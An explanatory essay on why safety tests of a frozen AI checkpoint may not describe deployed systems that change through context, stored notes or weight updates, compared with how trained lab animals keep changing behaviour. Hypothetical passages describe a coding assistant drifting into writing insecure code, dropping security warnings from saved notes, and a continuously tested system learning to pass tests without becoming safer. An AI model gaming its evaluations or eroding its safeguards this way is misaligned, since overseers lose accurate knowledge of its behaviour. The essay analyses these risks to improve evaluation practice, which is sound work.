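# Frozen Models and Learning Animals: What Testing a Snapshot Misses About Behaviour After Deployment

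## What a test of a frozen model measures

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Chatbots, coding assistants and most other current AI products run on such networks. A developer sets the weights by training, saves them, tests the saved version for dangerous abilities and bad habits, and then releases it to the public, who may use it for months. Companies and regulators treat the test results as a description of what the public is using. Whether they are right depends on how much the product's behaviour changes after the test. A released model is usually called "frozen", but its behaviour can change in more ways than that word suggests.

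### Training, saving and releasing a network

Training starts from random weights. Yang and Wang (2020) describe the standard procedure in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*. The network receives an input, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, and outputs a guess at the digit. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between the guess and the right answer into a single number, the loss. The training program then works out whether raising each weight slightly would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, the change in the weights is −η ∂L/∂θ, where θ is all the weights together, L is the loss and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step.

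A network with a single weight can illustrate the rule. Suppose the output is the weight times the input, and the loss is half the squared error. With a weight of 0.5 and an input of 2, the output is 1. If the right answer is 3, the output falls short by 2. The rule multiplies this shortfall by the input, which gives 4, and then by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.4, to 0.9. The same input now gives 1.8, which falls short by 1.2. Training a large language model repeats this kind of step many times, adjusting billions of weights at once. In a network with several layers, an algorithm called backpropagation carries the error backwards from the output so that the weights in every layer can be corrected. When there is no right answer to compare with, developers can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a numerical reward.

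Training a network requires a loss function or a source of rewards, a supply of examples, and a program to compute the weight updates, all of which are outside the network. None of these is needed to run the trained network. Running it computes an output from an input without changing the weights, so a released model does not learn from a mistake just by making it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, divides the development of a commercial system into stages. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and partly by reinforcement learning. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a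 saved copy of the model's weights at one moment, and the developer eventually picks one to release. The released system also includes a good deal of other software. The report gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. After release, the developer gathers feedback and issues updates, often by more fine-tuning.

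### What benchmarks and red-teaming measure

A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AdvBench, for example, is a public set of 520 harmful requests that testers use to measure what share a model complies with. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the system, looking for wording or tricks that get past its safeguards, and they can change tactics as they go. Some evaluators also test agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out long tasks. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves agent tests out of its guidance on automated evaluation because they raise separate questions, such as how to build the software around the model and the sealed environment it runs in.

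Testers use these instruments to estimate a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, and its propensities, which are what it tends to do. An assistant that could write working malware but nearly always declines has the capability but little of the propensity. A list of blunt requests for malware measures only how often it declines.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a safety evaluation as an inference from a model's performance on the test to its behaviour in conditions the test did not cover. This inference requires a large enough sample. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, a tester needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful answers below five per cent. The prompts must also resemble those in real use, and good performance must extend beyond the prompts tested, because otherwise the model may only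 have learned to pass the test. Kaur adds that a harm rate depends on the method of provoking harm, the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and the way they sample, as well as on the model.

These requirements are hard to meet even for a model that doesn't change. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests miss the complexity of real tasks. Kaur's arithmetic also assumes an unchanging model, since it treats the prompts as roughly independent draws with one constant rate of harm. This fits a model that carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, but a system whose answers depend on its earlier ones has no such constant rate.

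### A remark about animals

Neuroscientists studying decision-making incidentally discovered the limits of networks that have stopped learning. Some of them use small neural networks as stand-ins for laboratory animals, training a network on the same task as a rat or a monkey and comparing its internal activity with recordings from the animal's brain. This is useful because a researcher can inspect every connection in a network and can train thousands of networks on one task to see how many different solutions emerge.

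In *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition*, Musall, Urai and colleagues (2019) recommended using trained neural networks to study animal behaviour, but described two related ways in which networks differ from animals. First, researchers train a network once and then leave its connection weights fixed, while "animals continually update and refine their behavior". They thought this acceptable for understanding "instantaneous snapshots" of behaviour, but "highly problematic" for understanding how animals learn or how their brain activity changes over time. Second, a brain contains both the circuits that produce behaviour and the machinery that teaches it new behaviour, whereas researchers train a network with auxiliary software that they then discard. They suggested reinforcement learning as a possible way round the limitation.

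Musall and colleagues were writing about models of the brain, not AI safety. In the laboratory, a static network is a poor model of an animal that changes. Writers on AI evaluation made the corresponding point about commercial systems in 2026. Safety testers examine a fixed version of a system, but the product people use may change afterwards. A snapshot can be enough for a neuroscientist who only wants to explain one moment of a rat's behaviour, but not for a safety tester, whose result is supposed to hold for the months after the test.

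### The assumption behind a snapshot test

A tester who examines one checkpoint and reports on "the model" is assuming what Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), call temporal and user invariance, which means that the same input produces the same distribution of outputs on any day and for any user. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently on two tries without having changed, as long as the odds of each answer stay the same.

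Pacchiardi and colleagues put the assumption into a simple notation. Call everything in a system that carries past experience into its next response the state. It includes the weights, the text of the conversation so far and any notes the system has saved. The chance of a given output is then

p(output | state, input),

which reads as the probability of the output given the state and the input. A tester starts the system in its release state, z₀, tries many inputs and so estimates p(output | z₀, input). A user who arrives three weeks later gets p(output | z, input), where z is whatever the state has become by then. In the fuller notation z has two labels, one for the session (a single continuous interaction) and one for the turn within it. After every turn an update mechanism produces the next state from the present one, using the input, the output and whatever feedback came back from the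 surroundings.

Pacchiardi and colleagues define a frozen system as one in which z equals z₀ at every turn of every session. The user and the tester of such a system face the same probabilities for every input. If z has changed, this is no longer guaranteed. Some answers may well stay the same. For example, an assistant that has stored a customer's billing address will presumably solve an equation as it did before, but the original test did not check this, so it would have to be checked separately.

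Two copies of the same release can also diverge, because each copy's outputs affect its later inputs. When a user reacts to an answer, the reaction becomes the next input, and both the answer and the reaction change the copy's state. Nobody can read behaviour directly from a state made of billions of numbers, so Pacchiardi and colleagues instead describe a system by its capabilities and propensities, much as psychologists describe a person by traits rather than by life history or genes.

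### Four levels and one coding assistant

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by what carries experience forward.

| Level | What carries experience forward | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change |
| In-context | The context window, meaning the text the model can read at one time | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | Notes, records or skills that the system saves outside its weights | Across sessions |
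| Parameter-based | The weights, or other settings of the system itself | Across sessions |

A hypothetical coding assistant helps distinguish the levels. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, describes it in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). The assistant passes its pre-release tests because it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default.

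Suppose first that this assistant handles each request with no record of earlier ones. It is then a frozen system, and the results of a test in January still apply in June.

A frozen model's behaviour can still change during a conversation, because the model reads the conversation so far. For example, a programmer might paste in an old project that puts user input directly into database commands, a well-known security weakness, and ask for more matching code over forty exchanges. The assistant may begin to copy the weakness into code that it would have written safely at the first exchange, even though its weights haven't changed since the test. When the programmer closes the session, the text disappears, and the next session starts from the state the testers saw.

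If the assistant also has a file for notes, it can record that this team wants no security warnings on internal tools, and read the note at the start of each session. When the programmer opens a new session the following Monday, the warnings are already missing. The testers had examined an assistant with an empty file. Many people mistake this sort of memory for learning in the full sense. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot which seems to remember its user is consulting a separate database, and compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

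In the last case, the developer retrains the assistant on how programmers respond to its suggestions. Barez describes how some programmers might object when the assistant refuses a request, many of them with a legitimate reason for asking, such as testing their own company's defences. Training that rewards user satisfaction would then pick up this pattern and lower the assistant's threshold for complying, even though no one had attacked the system. If all users share the new weights, the lower threshold also applies to people who never objected to a refusal.

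Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, runs a real assistant on this pattern. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. While the model, Composer, serves users, the company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from their interactions and converts the users' responses into rewards, which the training program uses to adjust the weights. The company then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours. The company tests each version, but this schedule leaves little time for a long red-team exercise, and the results may describe the deployed product for only a few hours.

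The invariance assumption is that the assistant is the same over time and for every user. How much of it fails depends on who shares a change. After an update to the weights everyone uses, the assistant is no longer the same over time, but all users still have the same assistant on any given day. If the assistant keeps a private file of notes for each user, it also differs between users.

As long as the weights stay fixed, the network is one mathematical function, and the conversation and notes are inputs to it. A tester could in principle feed it long conversations and well-filled notes files before release. Leaving them out is a sampling failure of the kind Kaur's second requirement covers, because the test inputs then do not resemble the real ones. Changing the weights produces a different function, and testing the old version cannot sample the new version's answers, whatever prompts the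 tester chooses.

### The claim that evaluations expire

According to Barez, present-day testing works because the model is a fixed snapshot. A government institute tests a model and writes a report, and the same model is then released. The report stays valid until the next release, when the institute can test again. If the model's weights change during use, people end up using a series of untested successors, and the evaluation has what Barez calls a "half-life". Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because the system would also learn from the tests and might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

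Barez did not think this had happened yet. According to the same account, the deployed models of Anthropic and OpenAI were not learning from their conversations with users in January 2026, and continual learning at scale in frontier models (the most capable ones) was still fairly far off. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, likewise reported that researchers had yet to make such learning robust enough for large language models. Research on letting a model's weights change has continued since then, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) reports experiments in which a language model edits its own weights. Composer is harder to classify because it follows the order Barez describes for ordinary updates (feedback, training, testing, then deployment) but completes in hours what takes Barez's imaginary assistant months.

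The disagreement about timing comes partly from how "continual learning" is defined. In his essay, Barez reserves the term for changes to the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, also apply it to context and stored memory. Both are already in wide use, so on that definition the assumption behind snapshot tests is failing now. Their definition excludes new releases and any fine-tuning that a user orders, because someone deliberately decides to make those changes.

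The essay sets memory apart because it is easier to repair. Someone who finds a harmful document in a system's memory can delete it, while no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to worry more about changes to the weights. Easy repair does less to keep the test result accurate, because an assistant that reads a bad note every Monday behaves differently from the version that passed the test until someone finds the note.

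## How trained animals keep changing their behaviour

Musall and colleagues contrasted fixed networks with animals that keep refining their behaviour. Much of the evidence about the animals comes from experiments in which a mouse or rat makes the same small decision thousands of times. Experimenters set the rule and record every choice, so they can check whether the animal's behaviour ever stops changing. If it did, the animal would have a fixed policy, like a frozen system. A given stimulus would produce the same odds of a left or right choice on any day, whatever had happened on earlier trials.

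### Experts that still respond to the last trial

A fixed policy should be easiest to find in a task where only the current stimulus matters. Oesch, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Anterior cingulate neurons combine outcome monitoring of past decisions with ongoing movement*, gave 12 mice such a task. Each mouse poked its nose into a central port and watched flashes for one second. It then had to go to the right port if the flashes came faster than 12 per second, and to the left port if they came more slowly. The rule never changed and the trials came in random order, so remembering the last trial could not help. The mice took about eleven weeks to learn the task and then performed it well.

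The mice still took the previous trial into account. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each choice from the current flash rate, the mouse's previous choice, and whether that choice earned a reward. The flash rate had a strong influence, but the mice also tended to repeat a choice that had just earned them water. Errors had a weaker and less consistent effect, and anything two trials back had almost none. This habit reduced the mice's rewards, and they performed worse in sessions where the previous trial had more influence relative to the flashes.

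This does not prove that the policy was changing. A mouse could follow one unchanging rule that takes the last outcome as an input, much as a chatbot with fixed weights takes in the conversation so far. The same flashes could then produce different odds of each choice on two occasions, so the mouse would not be frozen, but a researcher could still describe its behaviour completely by looking at pairs of consecutive trials. To find out whether the rule itself changes, researchers need a model in which the rule can change over time.

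Oesch and colleagues also recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that tracks the outcomes of decisions. A computer program could use this activity to identify which of four kinds of trial (correct or incorrect, left or right) had just taken place, with 78 per cent accuracy against 25 per cent for guessing. The signal was no clearer in sessions where the mouse relied more on the previous trial. The brain apparently keeps a record of recent outcomes even when the animal makes little use of it, and this record would be useful if the rule changed.

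### A regression whose weights change over time

The usual way to describe a trained animal is to pool its choices over many sessions and fit one curve to them, which assumes that the policy stayed the same throughout. Roy, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, dropped this assumption. Their method, PsyTrack, gives the probability of a rightward choice on trial t as

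p(right) = logistic(w_t · x_t), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x_t is a list of things that might affect the choice, such as the stimulus, the previous choice and a constant that stands for a general preference for one side. The list w_t gives the strength of each influence. Roy and colleagues call these strengths weights, but "decision weights" is a safer name because the numbers summarise observed behaviour, not the connections in a network. The model multiplies each influence by its decision weight, adds the results, and uses the logistic function to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

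After each trial the decision weights take a small random step:

w_(t+1) = w_t + ε_t

The step for each decision weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation, σ, specific to that weight. If every σ is zero, the weights never change and the animal has a fixed policy, so the model can fit a settled animal if the data support one. A separate set of step sizes allows for larger changes overnight, between sessions.

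Suppose the stimulus is +1 when a pattern appears on the right of a screen, −1 when it appears on the left, and 0 when the screen is blank. The mouse has a decision weight of 3 for the stimulus. Its bias, the decision weight on the constant, starts at 0 and later rises to 1.

| | Bias 0 | Bias 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rightward choices, pattern on the left | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Rightward choices, blank screen | 50.0% | 73.1% |
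| Rightward choices, pattern on the right | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy when a pattern appears | 95.3% | 93.1% |

The bias makes the mouse slightly better on one side and worse on the other, so most of the effect cancels out in the average. Accuracy falls by only about two percentage points, while the share of rightward choices on the blank screen rises from half to nearly three in four. An experimenter would need roughly a thousand scored trials before the change and a thousand after it to detect the fall in accuracy at two standard errors. Detecting the shift in bias with the same confidence would take only about 35 blank trials before and 35 after.

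Roy and colleagues found a more extreme case in a real mouse from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups that trains mice on one standard task. The mouse sees a striped pattern (a grating) on the left or right of a screen and turns a small wheel to bring it to the centre. During its first nine sessions, this mouse scored no better than chance, but its preference kept moving between left and right, a change that the score alone did not reveal. In the tenth session, its decision weights for left and right gratings began to separate, and by the sixteenth it was about 80 per cent correct.

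An animal can also be right to change its policy. Later in training, the experimenters showed the grating on one side in 80 per cent of the trials in a block, then switched sides without warning for the next block. After several weeks of this, the mouse's bias shifted back and forth with the blocks. Roy and colleagues calculated that its expected accuracy in one session was 86.1 per cent, and that an ideal bias, set with advance knowledge of every switch, would have raised this only to 89.3 per cent.

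They also applied the method to 19 rats that had to compare the loudness of two sounds. Early in training, the previous trial influenced choices more than the sounds did. When one rat's last choice and the last correct answer were both on the left, it went right on only 16 per cent of the trials where right was correct. The influence of the previous trial shrank as the rat learned, but it had not disappeared after 11,000 trials.

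PsyTrack estimates several decision weights for every trial, but each trial yields only one choice, so its estimates depend on the assumption that the weights change smoothly. If an animal switches suddenly in the middle of a session, PsyTrack wrongly shows a gradual change. The smoothing even made the mouse appear to anticipate the end of a block, which Roy and colleagues identified as largely an artefact.

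A random walk also doesn't explain why a decision weight moves. Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, added to the random step a term that depends on the animal's last choice and its reward, and fitted this model to 31 mice from the same collaboration. It fit the data better than the random walk alone. The fit suggested that a mouse learns one side of the task faster than the other, and that after an error it is slightly more likely to make the same mistake on the next trial. The speed of learning also changed during training. Separating the weight's movement into learning and noise is useful because an observer who knows the rewards can partly predict the learning.

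### Sudden switches between strategies

In *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning*, Bruijns, Lau and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1.9 million trials from 134 mice learning the International Brain Laboratory task. They wanted to describe sudden changes in behaviour as well as gradual ones, so they used an infinite hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model assumes that an animal is always in one of several states, each with its own policy, and switches between them. Researchers infer the states from the animal's choices. In the "infinite" version, they do not fix the number of states in advance, so the model can add one whenever the animal does something new. Bruijns and colleagues also let the policy within each state shift gradually between sessions.

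Almost all the mice went through three stages. At first they ignored where the grating was. Then they responded to gratings on one side of the screen and more or less guessed on the other. Finally they responded to both sides, and they spent most of their training refining this skill. Most new states appeared at the very start of a session, so a mouse could end one day with one policy and begin the next with another. Sensitivity to the gratings grew both gradually and in jumps, but side preferences changed mostly in jumps.

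About 330 trials into its twelfth session, a mouse known as KS014 abruptly began answering "right" to gratings on the left. It recovered after around 50 trials. Bruijns and colleagues suspect inattention, since the mouse had already shown that it could do the task. Its performance looked equally good before and after the lapse, but it was in a different state each time, with errors on opposite sides of the screen. A 50-trial test could have fallen within the lapse or missed it entirely, and a score for the good periods alone would not have shown that the errors had switched sides.

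These results come from animals still in training, so they are limited evidence about trained ones. The experimenters introduced fainter gratings as each mouse improved and often repeated a stimulus after a mistake to discourage one-sided habits. Some of the changes in behaviour were therefore responses to changes in the task. Whether a change counts as sudden or gradual also depends on a model setting that controls how far a state can shift between sessions. Bruijns and colleagues chose one value for all the mice and note that the right value may differ between animals.

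### Different strategies behind the same score

Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, ruled out the changing task as an explanation by using a similar wheel task with the full set of stimuli from the first day to the last. Of 40 mice, 30 learned it to at least 70 per cent accuracy, using different strategies. Some learned how to respond to gratings on each side. Others learned only one association, such as turning the wheel one way for a grating on the left, and turned it the other way whenever that grating was absent. This shortcut worked because each trial had at most one grating, and both kinds of mice reached similar accuracy.

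A tester could not tell which strategy a mouse had from its scores on ordinary trials. Showing a blank screen would help, because a one-sided mouse responds to it exactly as it does to a grating on the side it has never learned about. The two strategies could also fail in different ways if the experimenter later changed the task, for example by showing two gratings at once.

Liebana and colleagues found that a mouse's preference in the first days predicted its strategy weeks later. Mice that initially preferred one side became more sensitive to gratings on that side. The early preference seems to have been partly inborn and partly due to luck, such as which choices happened to earn rewards on blank trials, so chance events at the beginning had effects that lasted for weeks.

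Bruijns and colleagues found no such link. Of the 56 mice that suddenly entered the one-sided stage, 31 had earlier preferred the same side and 25 had not, which is about what chance would produce. The difference may come from the training, because Bruijns and colleagues repeated stimuli after errors, which works against early preferences, while Liebana and colleagues kept their task unchanged. Whether an animal's early behaviour predicts its later behaviour may well depend on how people train it. The two groups also compared different things. Liebana and colleagues mainly predicted sensitivity to each side, while Bruijns and colleagues compared the direction of the bias.

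An expert mouse's policy keeps changing, but within a fairly narrow range as long as the task stays the same. Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, trained 140 mice to proficiency in seven laboratories, with the same equipment and procedures. The fastest mouse needed 3 days and the slowest 59, but once the mice were proficient, their performance no longer differed significantly between laboratories. Part of this agreement follows from the definition of proficiency, which required low bias, good sensitivity and few careless errors in three consecutive sessions. Even so, such agreement would be unlikely if a trained animal might do almost anything next.

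### Changed rules and suppressed responses

Behaviour changes more when the experimenter alters the rule. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats choose between two arms of a maze. One arm gives a large reward rarely and the other gives a small reward often. After a block of trials, the experimenter changes the size or probability of a reward without any signal, and the rats have to discover the change by trying the arms.

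Durstewitz and colleagues draw several lessons from experiments of this type. Animals often need only a couple of trials to learn a new rule, whereas training a network by small weight adjustments can take up to billions of repetitions. The animals' performance tends to change abruptly, along with neural activity in the prefrontal cortex and other areas. Animals also keep trying other options when the rule is stable. This wastes rewards in a laboratory task with a fixed rule, but food sources in the wild can run out, and an animal that never checked the alternatives would eventually go hungry. Some errors by expert animals may be such exploration, though it is hard to tell exploration from a lapse of attention using only a record of left and right choices.

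Extinction has the most direct bearing on testing. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the experimenter stops delivering the food, the rat gradually stops pressing. According to Durstewitz and colleagues, the old response is suppressed and remains available, rather than being forgotten or unlearned. When the reward comes back, the response can return quickly. At the end of extinction, a tester who only counted lever presses would give this rat the same score, close to zero, as one that had never seen a lever, even though the two would behave very differently the next time a press produced food.

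In AI evaluation terms, the rat has kept the capability and lost most of the propensity. A low rate of a behaviour during a test is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour will stay rare when the rewards change. The tester would have to bring back the reward and see how quickly each rat starts to press to tell the two apart.

### Changing neurons, stable behaviour

An animal's neural activity can also change while its behaviour stays the same. In what neuroscientists call representational drift, the pattern of activity that goes with a familiar stimulus or action shifts over days or weeks, but the animal performs just as before.

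Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed individual neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where they had to turn left or right depending on the colour of the walls, and their performance stayed mostly stable at an expert level. On any single day, particular neurons in the posterior parietal cortex were active at particular places in the maze. Over several weeks, these places changed so much that the pattern approached a random reshuffling. Only about 2 per cent of the neurons carried usable information about the required turn on every day that the researchers could identify them. Silencing this brain region in another group of mice lowered accuracy from about 85 per cent to just above chance, which shows that the mice needed it for the task.

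Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found the same in a brain region that many had thought responsible for identifying smells. They trained a computer program to recognise smells from the activity of a mouse's neurons on one day, and 32 days later the program's accuracy was close to chance. In another group of mice, they paired one smell with a mild electric shock. These mice kept trying to escape that smell throughout the experiment, even though the neural activity it produced drifted about as fast as the activity for neutral smells. For smells that the mice met every day, drift slowed to less than half its usual rate, then sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

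Behaviour may stay stable because the drift is not entirely random. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed recordings from mouse parietal cortex and found that drift mostly spared the combinations of activity that other brain areas would need to read. Some of the drift still gradually degraded any fixed way of reading the signal, so it is likely that the areas using the signal have to keep adjusting too, and that the animal has to keep learning in order to go on doing the same thing.

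In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days, while a robotic headpiece guided the animals around a figure-of-eight maze. Activity in four regions drifted at similar speeds, and much of the drift resembled a rotation. Individual neurons changed their roles, but the relations between the patterns for different places in the maze stayed roughly the same, as the distances between cities stay the same when someone turns a map. Schoonover and colleagues had found that the relations between patterns for very different smells drifted too, so this stability may not hold in every part of the brain.

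Neuroscientists also disagree about what causes drift. One review of theories, in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, mentions three possible causes within the brain: random changes in the connections between neurons, gradual refinement of the brain's solution to a task, and the storage of new memories on top of old ones. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, suggest that some drift comes from behaviour that researchers have not measured.

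Researchers tracked the eyes of fourteen adults who looked at the same photographs in six sessions over two to four weeks. The further apart two sessions were, the more each participant's gaze differed between them. For each session, the researchers then dimmed the parts of each photograph that a participant had not looked at and fed the dimmed photographs to an artificial network modelled on the visual system. The network's weights were fixed and only its input changed, yet its internal activity drifted from session to session.

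Peters and colleagues had checked for this kind of explanation. They recorded each mouse's position, speed, acceleration and the force it applied to the headpiece, and removed the influence of these measurements from the neural data. The drift slowed slightly but did not stop. This is compatible with the result from Yuan and colleagues, because Peters and colleagues did not measure eye movements. Yuan and colleagues showed that changes in gaze are enough to cause drift in a model, but not how much of the drift in a real brain they cause.

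Both sides of the dispute accept that internal activity can change a great deal while the behaviour an experimenter cares about stays the same. For someone testing a system, this matters more than the dispute. In a network, too, a difference in internal activity between two dates is a reason to test behaviour again, but it cannot replace the test. It also does not prove that anyone has changed the weights, since Yuan and colleagues produced drift without changing them.

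### How far the comparison with networks goes

A network is much easier to test than an animal. Bruijns and colleagues point out that each animal provides only one sample of a learning curve. Nobody can return a mouse to its tenth session and run the eleventh again with different rewards. A developer can save a network, start a thousand copies from the same point, give each a different experience and compare the results. The developer could test whether an early accident determines later behaviour, as it seemed to in the mice Liebana and colleagues studied, by repeating the accident in some copies and leaving it out of others.

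Testing also changes an animal. The blank screen in the worked example would be an excellent test of a mouse's bias, but in practice experimenters reward choices on blank trials at random. Liebana and colleagues found that these chance rewards helped create the biases they were studying. With a network, testers can avoid this problem by pausing it and testing a copy, which leaves the original unchanged, but they must copy its whole state, not just the weights.

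Some of the variation in animals has no obvious counterpart in a network, so we can learn little about software from it. For example, mice work for water, and they slow down or lose interest as a session goes on and their thirst fades. In its guidelines, the International Brain Laboratory suggests ending a session when a mouse takes five times as long over its trials as it did at the start.

A more important difference is that the expert mice of Oesch and colleagues still received water for each correct choice, so in a sense their training never ended. A typical released network no longer learns from feedback, because its developer has switched the feedback off. It would be fairer to compare the mice with Cursor's Composer, which its developer keeps retraining.

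The animal experiments also cannot show which kind of change in an AI system to worry about. A network can adapt to its context without changing its weights, but Durstewitz and colleagues write that animals have no such clear distinction. When a rat adjusts to a new rule, it may be altering the connections in its brain, using existing connections to work out which familiar rule applies, or doing both. We cannot tell which from its behaviour alone, so we cannot use the speed at which rats adapt to estimate how fast a model's weights would change in use.

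Developers choose to fix a network's weights after training, but they don't have to. Liebana and colleagues built a network that keeps adjusting its weights in response to rewards, and it reproduced the mice's successive stages and diverging strategies. Developers usually stop the updates because retraining is expensive and because a network that learns new tasks tends to lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Durstewitz and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this forgetting, such as penalising large changes to the weights, freezing part of the network, or mixing old examples in with new ones. Another method keeps a network able to learn by regularly resetting a small share of the units that contribute least. A developer who uses any of these methods no longer has the fixed system that a snapshot test assumes but, unlike a researcher working with mice, can still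 save a copy before every update.

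## How behaviour changes within a session while the weights stay fixed

A network can keep learning after its developer stops adjusting its weights. Researchers knew this long before there were chatbots. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) cites a 2002 overview of "adaptive behavior with fixed weights". Anyone who tests a released model therefore has to ask how much its behaviour can change during one session, and whether a test at the start would give any warning of the change.

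### A network that learns from rewards with fixed weights

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) presents a theory about the brain and clearly demonstrates how behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed. It describes a recurrent network, in which the activity at each step feeds into the next, so that the network carries traces of what has just happened. The network was trained on a long series of "two-armed bandit" problems. On each trial it chose left or right, and each side gave a reward with some probability, such as 25 per cent on the left and 75 per cent on the right. The probabilities changed with each new problem. The network's inputs included its last action and the reward that followed.

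Reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights during training. The researchers then fixed them and presented further problems. On each, the network tried both sides and gradually settled on the better one, taking longer when the odds were close (60 against 40 per cent). It learned about as efficiently as standard algorithms that people had designed for such problems.

Since the weights were the same on the first trial and the hundredth, the learning must have taken place in the network's activity. Wang and colleagues call this meta-reinforcement learning, because a learning procedure that adjusts the weights has produced a second one that runs without adjusting them. The second procedure can be quite unlike the first. When the two probabilities in every training problem added up to one, the network found the better side faster, since a failure on the left was also evidence for the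 right. In a task that alternated between steady and fluctuating payoffs, the network learned faster while the payoffs fluctuated, as human volunteers do. Its learning rates within the task were orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used to adjust its weights.

They also simulated an experiment by psychologist Harry Harlow. A monkey chooses between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hides food. After six tries, the experimenter replaces both objects with new ones. Practised monkeys guess once on each new pair and make no mistakes after that. Some of the trained networks did the same with pictures, but only 14 of 50 reached the top level of performance, so training does not reliably produce this ability.

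A tester who examined the bandit network on its first trial would find no lasting preference for either side. A hundred trials later, it might choose the right-hand side almost every time. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the network's activity is part of its state, which has changed over those trials.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in this way, with the chemical messenger dopamine driving the slower changes to its connections. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes supporting evidence from an experiment in which the rewarded choice repeatedly switched. Learning within a session relied on recurrent activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, and learning across sessions relied on changes in the connections there. Brain experiments can thus sometimes separate two kinds of learning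 that look alike in an animal's choices.

### Three explanations of in-context learning

Most language models are transformers, a type of network in which all the text in the context window can influence the next word. The text therefore serves the same function as recurrent activity in the bandit network. If a prompt contains the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 9), followed by a 6, a capable model will probably infer the rule "double it and add one" and answer 13. This is called in-context learning, though Durstewitz and colleagues find the word "learning" slightly confusing because the model is not retrained. They also consider the mechanism poorly understood, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

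One explanation is that the transformer carries out gradient descent, the usual small-step training procedure. On this account, each layer performs one step on the examples in the prompt and holds the result in its activity, leaving the weights unchanged. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the evidence, which comes mainly from small transformers trained on problems like the number pairs above. These networks can imitate gradient descent and other classical methods of fitting a line, and one theoretical result shows that a simple transformer with the best possible weights performs exactly one step of a refined form of gradient descent.

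The analogy between in-context learning and gradient descent is hard to extend to commercial language models. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that the analogy is only a mathematical equivalence. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) calls the claims "too strong for real-world models". It argues that a gradient step averaged over a set of examples is the same in any order, but a language model's answer can change when the examples in its prompt are reordered. Durstewitz and colleagues add that the proofs assume weights unlike those of real models, and that hard problems need millions of steps. Llama 3.3 70B, a widely studied open model, has 80 layers, which would allow only 80 steps at one step per layer.

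Durstewitz and colleagues find it more plausible that the model retrieves similar examples, much as a smell brings back a memory, or that it interpolates between examples from its training. Researchers have found a possible component of such a mechanism in parts of the network called induction heads. According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), these seem to scan the context for a repeated pattern and copy what came next. Copying would explain why the coding assistant described earlier might reproduce an old project's security weakness. It explains the number pairs less well, because 13 appears nowhere in the prompt and the nearest example gives 9.

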